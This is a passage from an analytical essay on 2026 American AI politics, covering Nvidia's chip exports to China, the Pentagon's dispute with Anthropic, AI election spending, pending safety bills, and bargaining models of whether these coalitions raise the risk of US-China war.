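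Nvidia therefore won the argument in Washington but gained much less in China than it had hoped. Beijing's reluctance also weakens the case for exports, since a government that refuses American chips will not come to depend on them. However, supporters of exports can reply that China learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers.

### The chip dispute in late 2026

In November 2026 the export side lost ground. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Stanciuc, two people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had in some cases told staff to do so over the objections of other government departments.

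Huang resigned that month after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. Nvidia's board at first ruled out his return, then reinstated him six days later, saying that input from senior American officials had convinced it that he posed no security risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before the reinstatement. He also said that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

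Congress was less forgiving. House members questioned Huang for 12 hours on December 1, and a Republican committee chair then accused him of "willful blindness" to smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Two days later, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, the government must stop them. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk and called for limits on AI development at home.

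The same day, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but BIS could still license the H200 case by case. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain.

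### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic had one of the July 2025 Pentagon contracts, and its Claude models were the first of their kind on classified military networks. The two sides could not agree on how the Pentagon could use the models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

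In February 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and blacklisted it from federal contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the lesson was that military rules could not be left "in the hands of one private company". *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) treats the episode as part of the military's long dependence on rented technology that it has limited ability to inspect or control. A supplier's conditions matter more to the military when it cannot build the technology itself.

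Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. According to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

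The military was itself divided. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the Air Force wrote to many of the largest contractors in mid-July, giving them until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could disregard the instruction for now.

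The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout. Its senior officials argued that losing Mythos would make it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The government was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. An official who had recently left said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

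The Pentagon still planned to drop Anthropic's models, but in late October Toh and Mullins found it unclear whether the military had an adequate replacement.

### How other AI companies responded

Anthropic's rivals took the work, first OpenAI in February and then the seven companies that signed classified-network agreements in May. One official said the Pentagon had integrated a Google Gemini model within four days of its commercial release.

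OpenAI says its agreement rules out much the same uses that Anthropic had tried to exclude. If so, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to letting the supplier decide when they applied. Michael's comment suggests the same, and Toh and Mullins observe that the other companies' agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control. But redactions prevent the public from comparing the contracts.

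These companies shared an interest in resisting the blacklist, since any of them might one day refuse a military request. But they also had a strong incentive to win Anthropic's customers, and their contracts suggest that this mattered more to them. They behaved like competitors dealing separately with a powerful buyer.

### Chinese models in American companies

Commercial and security interests also conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among these businesses. The companies use the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize.

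The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. These measures would help American developers of competing models and hurt companies that prefer the cheaper Chinese ones.

So far the government has been stricter with American developers. In August, officials told OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies that it would review their new models for dangerous abilities. The review exempted open models, including many Chinese ones, and an executive at a company that officials had briefed said this made no sense. A coalition of AI companies and security agencies would have had an obvious reason to review foreign competitors' models too. But the government may have exempted open models because it cannot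 easily stop people from downloading one that a foreign company has already published.

### Why the fights count against a coalition

Technology firms and security agencies do not look much like a coalition when firms sell advanced chips to China and the agencies blacklist one of their own best suppliers. Nvidia wants to sell as many chips as it can, while many security officials want to keep those chips out of China. Neither supports the other's goal in exchange for support for its own, as logrolling would require.

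Critics sometimes exaggerate this point. The United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips to China, and it did not entirely stop using Anthropic's models. But the disputes concern central interests, namely Nvidia's access to a major market and what the military could do with Anthropic's main product.

American policy has also changed too often to reflect a settled bargain. BIS restricted H20 exports in the spring of 2025 and approved them in August. Contractors had to remove Anthropic's software in July, then received permission to keep it. Imperial Germany's coalition, by contrast, kept its fleet and grain tariffs for years. If the alleged American coalition were as powerful, it should have been able to prevent at least some of these reversals.

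### Why a coalition might fight anyway

Groups that trade favors disagree by definition, as Germany's landowners and industrialists did. Quarrels alone therefore don't disprove a coalition, since they also occur in the cases that best fit Snyder's theory.

Members also have reason to bargain hard over their shares. A security official might threaten to block chip sales to get a bigger budget, and a company might threaten to withdraw its models to get better terms. This would look like a feud to outsiders until the parties reached a deal. Members may punish one another for breaking a bargain, and the blacklist could have been such a punishment, meant partly to warn the other AI companies.

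But if conflict is explained as bargaining inside the coalition, then both conflict and cooperation count as evidence for the theory, and nothing that happens could count against it. Anyone who defends the theory this way has to specify what members of a logrolling coalition would not do.

### What logrolling would rule out

We should not expect a group that can block a project to lose repeatedly on its most important issue without getting something in return. Suppose that chip sales to China are worth 5 to the exporters and -4 to the security officials. In a logroll, the officials agree to the sales because the exporters help them win something worth more than 4 on another issue. If the president overrules the officials without compensating them, they lose 4. The chips are sold in both cases, so the cases differ only in whether the officials are compensated.

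The officials received no visible compensation for the H200 sales. The conditions on the sales reduced their losses, but that is a compromise on the same issue. The 25 percent goes to the government as a whole, and the departments that reportedly objected have no special claim to it. No evidence connects the sales to the Pentagon's very large budget request for fiscal 2027, which came a few months later, and the Pentagon would have wanted the money anyway.

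The payment is an openly acknowledged exchange, which is rare in this debate. Nvidia gave up part of its revenue in return for permission to sell. But it did not agree to support anyone else's project, so the arrangement is closer to a toll than to a logroll. It could still affect policy, because a government that takes a share of every sale has a reason to approve more sales.

Logrolling partners would also stop attacking each other's projects after a deal. One sign of a secret bargain might be that a group that had protested loudly suddenly stops. That has not happened with chips. Anthropic still called for tighter controls in September 2026, Nvidia's supporters still defended exports, and members of both parties still tried to restrict them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on export controls while he met China's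 leader.

The blacklist could have enforced a bargain only if Anthropic had broken one, and nobody has produced a promise by the company to allow every lawful use of its models. The negotiations failed because Anthropic would not make that promise, so the dispute was mainly about the terms of a sale. It is weak evidence for or against the claim that groups trade political support, but it shows that the administration was willing to use security powers against a company that refused its terms.

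The fights have not spread to faster permits for data centers or bigger budgets for military AI, which can go ahead whoever wins the argument over chips. But as with much of the AI Action Plan, technology firms and security agencies do not need to trade favors to get these policies.

### Are there two competing coalitions?

Perhaps there are two coalitions, one for denying chips to China and one for exporting them. Each side says its policy would help the United States lead. Kessler, for example, defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

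The denial side includes Anthropic, several former Biden officials and many members of Congress. It also includes conservative scholars such as Scissors and Wong (2026), who argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot try to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Its members differ widely on other subjects. Warren wants to rein in AI development, whereas Scott wants American companies to lead it. Their alliance on chips is not logrolling, because they already agreed on that issue and neither had to concede anything to the other.

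The export side looks somewhat more like a logrolling coalition because the parties had different aims. Nvidia wants customers, Sacks wanted the world to use American technology, and the White House gained revenue and something to offer in talks with Beijing. But permission to export the H200 served all of these aims, so nobody needed to support a project they disliked.

The two sides also change with the issue. On chips, Anthropic agrees with people who want a hard line against China, yet its worst conflict has been with the Pentagon. Nvidia's position on China troubles many of the same people, but the Pentagon signed an agreement to use the company's technology on classified networks. This evidence better fits two sides in an argument about chips than two durable coalitions, because durable alliances should have had more influence on the dispute over military use.

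These two sides are harder to merge than the Europe-first and Asia-first groups of 1950, because more spending cannot satisfy both. The government must either allow a chip's sale to China or block it. It can compromise by country, allowing sales to the Gulf states but not to China, which gives each side much of what it wants. It can also compromise by chip generation, allowing sales of the H200 but banning Blackwell, which leaves both sides partly dissatisfied.

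The defense bill of December 2026 takes the second course, but it covers so many subjects that it could also become a logroll. If Nvidia's supporters stopped opposing the Blackwell ban and the bill gave exporters something they had long wanted, such as more federal loans for sales to friendly countries, that would probably be a trade. If they opposed the ban to the end and lost, they would just have been outvoted.

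## Can other groups in American politics outvote the coalition?

Other groups can outvote the technology firms and security agencies on some questions. Voters have blocked data centers, and states have passed AI safety laws that part of the industry opposed. But by early December 2026, Congress had not passed binding safety rules for frontier AI companies. Snyder expects a democracy to restrain a self-serving coalition, because the people who pay for its projects can vote against them. They can do this only if they know enough about the policy and if the officials they elect decide it.

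### How few people make the decisions

Few companies can afford the chips needed to train a frontier model. When President Trump wanted safety promises from the industry in September 2026, he needed only six signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the result as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

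A concentrated industry does not always have concentrated political power. Even fewer companies make large airliners, and governments regulate them strictly. But aviation inspectors can examine an airliner themselves, whereas officials learn much of what they know about unreleased AI models from the developers. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is designing a system for AI companies to warn the government about hacks and other failures, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026). In October the officials in charge told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They would need this threat less if they could discover the failures themselves.

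Secrecy keeps the public even less informed. The NSA's tests of new models are classified and officials have redacted parts of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, so voters cannot judge these arrangements. Still, voters know more about AI than Americans knew about Soviet missiles during the missile gap, because anyone can try a released AI model and outside researchers can test it.

### What the election money bought

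Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Most of the money came from two opposing networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that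 it spend none of the money on elections.

The table shows some of the contests in which AI money played a part. It draws on The Next Web and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Contest | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
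| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (White counts nearly $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |

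Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that one aim of the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz is to punish such lawmakers. Bores's side spent more, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat may not show that the punishment worked.

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped Andrews, but Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First's candidate in Alabama wanted at least as much help from AI donors as Graham did, and he lost too. Party probably mattered more than AI in many of these races.

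Election results are also a poor measure of what the money achieved. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that backing likely winners rewards friendly politicians and inflates a committee's success rate. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry may have more influence than its losses suggest, because members of Congress may remember who gave them a donation even if they never needed it.

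The $79 million leaves out state races, which matter a good deal to Meta. Transformer reports that Meta set up one super PAC to shape AI policy in California and another to support state candidates who share its views.

Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished the midterms with just over $20 million, but it did not get the national set of rules it wanted. Before the election, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

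### Voters, states and courts

On election day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This was a defeat for AI companies, cloud companies and chip designers, which all want more data centers. But companies can try to build elsewhere, and such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong.

Candidates had noticed the public's mood. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in showing that they are popular. But campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so the count is fairly good evidence that this message appealed to voters.

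Most of the advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. They are weak evidence of whether voters want to sell chips to Saudi Arabia or let the Pentagon use AI to choose targets. Voters angry about electricity bills can block a data center without restraining the rest of an expansionist AI policy.

There is some evidence of wider doubts about racing. A poll for Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but they might answer differently after a campaign in which one candidate warned that slowing down would let China win.

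State governments have gone further than Congress. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require the testing that SB 1047 would have imposed. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

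States can also act through the courts. In October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Voters elect most state attorneys general, who do not answer to the White House, so a bargain made in Washington would not bind them. But these suits concern harm to consumers, and no state can sue to change export controls or the military budget.

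### What Congress has and has not passed

Congressional leaders decide which bills get a vote, so a bill can fail even if most members would support it. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the 11 would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

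The proposals became stricter in late 2026. The table shows where they stood in early December. Details of the first three bills come from Transformer, and those of the last from Reason.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Have independent organizations check models, without binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
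| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar |

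The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts have not become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of those three would override stronger state laws, which is a setback for Leading the Future. An earlier draft from June, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has since dropped that idea, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

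Anthropic wrote a bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to have a license. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

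The draft shows a limit to the argument that rival companies check one another. Anthropic funds the side that wants more regulation, yet its proposal would have made it hard for the government to stop a release. If Congress chose only between Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions, people outside the industry might get less protection than they wanted. But the critics forced Anthropic to promise changes, so companies were not the only groups with influence.

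Democrats will take control of Congress in January. They can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which could reduce the companies' advantage in information. They can also block the part of the Pentagon's AI budget that depends on reconciliation, if Republicans have not passed it by then. Passing new safety rules will be harder, because Trump can veto them until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

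### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members.

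The members therefore come from both the security agencies and technology investing. Vice President JD Vance also has ties to the industry. He worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, according to Transformer.

Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the groups it consults has a vote, and Trump's promise does not oblige the task force to follow their advice.

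The task force adopted its charter on October 15. It has 120 days from that date, until around February 12, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. At the October 15 meeting, it commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

The Trump AI task force has so far mainly produced a set of deadlines under the September accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is not legally binding and that company leaders helped set the deadlines. An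 auditor may also hesitate to criticize the company that pays it. The audits could still reveal something useful, especially if the auditors publish what they find.

The task force gives a small group of officials and companies considerable control over federal AI safety policy. But there is no public evidence that they have traded favors within it. The companies accepted mild commitments and the government got their cooperation, which is closer to a compromise than a logroll.

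### Does policy simply follow the president?

Another explanation is that American AI policy depends mostly on Trump and on whoever persuades him. His public statements did change quickly in the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By the end of the month he had signed the safety accord. In early November he said, according to Reuters, that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

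Trump's actions changed less than his words. The June order, the September accord and the task force all rely on voluntary cooperation, which most AI companies prefer to binding rules. He may also have been responding to voters when he spoke more warmly about safety in the fall, weeks before the midterms. Both explanations could be true even if he hadn't changed his mind about AI.

Some of Trump's decisions are harder to explain by any group's interests. Neither Nvidia nor the security officials had an obvious reason to want the government to take a share of chip sales to China, but Trump has long liked tariffs and deals that bring in money. His administration also blacklisted Anthropic, yet the company is now one of the six carrying out his safety accord. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic excluded, and the company's competitors had no reason to bring it back.

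Personal influence and organized interests are hard to separate because industry often reaches Trump through people he trusts. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. When such an adviser persuades the president, the presidential explanation and regulatory capture predict the same result. The next presidency will be a better test. If a president with different advisers and views keeps the same policies, organized groups probably matter more than Trump does.

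The presidential explanation also accounts for little of what Congress does. Trump permitted the H200 sales, but Republicans and Democrats in Congress have moved to restrict chip exports through the annual defense bill.

### How close is the United States to a cartelized system?

The United States is partly cartelized on AI, and the degree varies by decision. Military use of AI and the testing of new models come closest to Snyder's description, because a few officials and suppliers hold most of the information and outsiders have almost no say. Federal safety rules come next. Outsiders have stopped Congress from overriding state laws, but they have not passed rules of their own. Outsiders have more power over chip exports, where Congress is openly challenging Nvidia and the White House, and over data centers, which local voters can refuse.

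Even where decision-making is most concentrated, American politics differs from that of imperial Germany, where landowners, industrialists and officers could each block the others. In Washington, the president has overruled both Nvidia and the security officials, and has partnered with one of the companies the Pentagon likes least. Because the president can overrule them, technology firms and security agencies have less reason to trade favors.

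A binding safety law passed over the objections of the largest AI companies would be strong evidence against cartelization, particularly if the law gave government evaluators access to unreleased models. A law that overrode state AI rules in return for more military spending would be evidence for cartelization, and probably the clearest logroll in American AI policy so far. The task force's February report could also change the judgment. If it recommends only what the six companies have already accepted, and Congress does nothing more, a very small group will have set the federal rules for everyone else.

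## Would such coalitions make war between the United States and China more likely?

They could make war somewhat more likely, because rivalry makes it harder for the two governments to settle their disputes. A coalition that would suffer only part of the harm from a war has less reason to compromise, and an AI race gives both sides more ways to misjudge each other. AI companies don't want a war themselves. They profit from rivalry with China but would lose heavily in a war over Taiwan, where factories make many of their chips.

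### Why two unified states should find a settlement

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off agreeing to the eventual outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why states so often fail to do this. He assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker that counts all its own gains and losses.

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole territory, and each country would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it should accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.5. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it should accept any settlement that leaves A with no more than 0.7. Both countries therefore prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. This bargaining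 range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two countries' combined losses from the fighting itself.

The losses from war are measured relative to the value of what is at stake. If leaders in both countries believe that the territory is worth twice as much, the same deaths and destruction equal only 0.05 of its value for each country, and the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65. Threat inflation about AI could have this effect. An official who thinks that the leading country in AI will dominate the world forever may see the losses from almost any war as small by comparison.

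Fearon's result requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's territory and that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. He thinks states can divide almost anything, if only by adding money or concessions on other issues. When states say they cannot, he suspects domestic politics is usually the obstacle.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states that want a settlement may still fail to reach one. One is that each government knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory, and B overrates a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning a war at 0.7. B will then insist on at least 0.6 of the territory while A insists on at least 0.5, so no division can satisfy both.

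The other reason is that a state may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose A will soon be strong enough to have a 0.9 chance of winning. It will then refuse anything less than 0.8, leaving B with at most 0.2. B can expect 0.3 from fighting now. A could promise to keep giving B 0.4, but nobody could force A to honor the promise. If B cares mainly about the long run, it will prefer to fight before the balance shifts. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way.

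### When a coalition decides for the country

Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he considers them very important in practice. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Jackson and Morelli study this case. They define political bias as the decision-maker's share of the gains from a war divided by its share of the costs. If the ratio is above 1, the decision-maker has more to gain, relative to what it risks, than the country as a whole.

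The table applies a simplified version of this idea to A. B stays unified and will still let A have up to 0.7.

| Who decides for A | Lowest share A accepts | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| A coalition that feels half the costs of war | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| A coalition that feels none of the costs | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| A coalition that feels half the costs and gains 0.25 from fighting | 0.80 | None |
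| A coalition that feels all the costs and loses a further 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.70 |

A coalition that escapes half the costs of war still has many settlements to choose from, and even one that bears none of the costs needs only 0.6 to settle. Shifting costs onto other people cannot remove the bargaining range by itself, as long as B bears its own costs of fighting. But a private gain from war can remove it. If fighting brings the coalition something worth 0.25 that no settlement could provide, such as emergency powers, its minimum rises to 0.6 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.8, which is more than B would ever concede.

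The milder bias still does harm because it reduces the margin for error. If A's leaders feel the full costs, A and B can overestimate their chances by a combined 0.2 before the range disappears. If a coalition feels only half of A's costs, a combined 0.15 is enough to eliminate it. A coalition that also describes the rival as weaker than it looks makes such overestimates more likely.

Bias is especially dangerous when both countries' leaders have it. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two equally rich countries have equal chances of winning a war. War costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. A leader with a bias above 1.5 wants to attack. If the other leader is unbiased, a payment can prevent war unless the first leader's bias exceeds 3. But if both leaders have a bias above 1.5, no payment can prevent war. Bias is more dangerous in this example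 than in the table because a biased leader also cares less about the wealth their country would lose in a defeat.

Jackson and Morelli also find that a country can benefit from a biased leader, because a government that seems eager to fight can demand more in return for peace. Supporters of a hard line on China could use this finding to defend a hawkish coalition. But the advantage depends on correctly judging how much the other side will concede. When the model includes uncertainty about each country's future strength, countries that choose biased leaders sometimes end up at war.

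There is some evidence that politicians vote differently when a policy could harm them or their families. *No Kin in the Game*, by McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, compares members of Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had draft-age daughters during the 20th-century wars in which the United States used conscription. Having a draft-age son made a member 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and support recovered once the son was too old to serve. A vote against the draft is not necessarily a vote against the war, but these members were clearly not considering only the country's interests.

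### Who would gain from a war over Taiwan?

AI companies fit the last row of the table. A war over Taiwan would probably stop the island's chip exports, leaving Nvidia with little to sell and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unable to expand. Amazon and Microsoft could be left with half-empty data centers. These companies would therefore probably be willing to accept a worse settlement than the country as a whole would. People who distrust Nvidia's sales to China could reasonably worry about this willingness too.

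Weapons makers have more to gain from a war than other technology firms. A war would use up missiles and drones, and the Pentagon would order replacements from Lockheed, RTX and Anduril. But their factories need chips and Chinese minerals, which a war could cut off, so they might struggle to fill the orders. The security agencies would get more money and authority, but they would risk defeat and enormous loss of life. These are inferences from what each group does, and the groups' leaders may see their interests differently.

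Groups that could profit from war may be able to get similar benefits without it. Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, treats war as one way for a government to transfer wealth to influential people, and argues that its appeal depends on what the alternatives cost. When a government can reward its supporters cheaply in other ways, their influence has less effect on whether it goes to war. A long rivalry with China already provides contracts, loans and faster permits, so most members of the alleged coalition would probably profit most from a tense peace.

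The companies' stake in peace could shrink as chip production moves out of Taiwan. The factories that the CHIPS Act subsidizes would protect the United States if China blockaded Taiwan, but they would also reduce what American companies would lose in a war. The chip controls have a similar effect on China, which would lose less if a war destroyed the factories that make Taiwan's best chips, because it already cannot buy them. Neither change gives anyone a private gain from war, so they narrow the bargaining range without removing it.

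### How an AI race could still lead to war

An arms race does not have to end in war. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without fighting each other directly. Fearon accepts that mutual fear can cause arms races, but he points out that fear alone does not explain why states would fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Even a peaceful AI race could do serious damage, because companies in a hurry may neglect safety.

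But a coalition can help cause a war that none of its members wants. Kelly reads Snyder as saying that this happened in imperial Germany. An AI race could also help cause an unwanted war by making both of Fearon's problems worse.

AI adds to secrecy because governments cannot count a rival's AI abilities as they count its planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides could go to war with both expecting to win. One government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer networks. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to discover such mistakes.

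The race also makes promises harder to believe, because a country that built superintelligence might gain power very quickly. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defense. Either would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon, in later work they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems. But even a mistaken fear might lead a government to strike early in a crisis.

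Rendall and colleagues still doubt that either country would start a preventive war over AI in the near future, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a cyberattack might not stop a rival's program. The researchers think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. By late 2026, policymakers were less likely to dismiss superintelligence. METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and President Trump had created a task force with "Super Intelligence" in its name.

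Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason to expect peace. If they raised the damage from war in the example from 0.1 to 0.3 for each country, the range of possible settlements would widen to between 0.3 and 0.9. Governments would then have to make much larger mistakes before no possible settlement remained.

### Does China have a coalition of its own?

Bias is more dangerous when both countries have it, so the risk of war also depends on who decides policy in Beijing. In 2012 Kelly proposed China as a test of Snyder's theory over the next decade or two. China had industrialized quickly, its nationalist elites believed the international system was holding it back, and other countries might unite against it.

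Kelly classed China with Germany and Japan, although China industrialized later than the Soviet Union. He argued that Mao Zedong's economic policies were too erratic to make him a modernizing dictator like Stalin. Deng Xiaoping, who started China's rapid growth, governed more like a broker among interest groups, and Kelly thought Deng's successors were finding those groups harder to control.

A Chinese coalition for technological self-sufficiency might include the army, state planners and chip manufacturers. The army would want weapons that do not depend on American parts, the planners would want an economy that foreign governments could not put pressure on, and the chipmakers would want customers who could not buy from Nvidia. Self-sufficiency would serve all three, so they would have little to trade. AI companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are more likely partners for a trade because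 they want the best chips available, wherever they come from.

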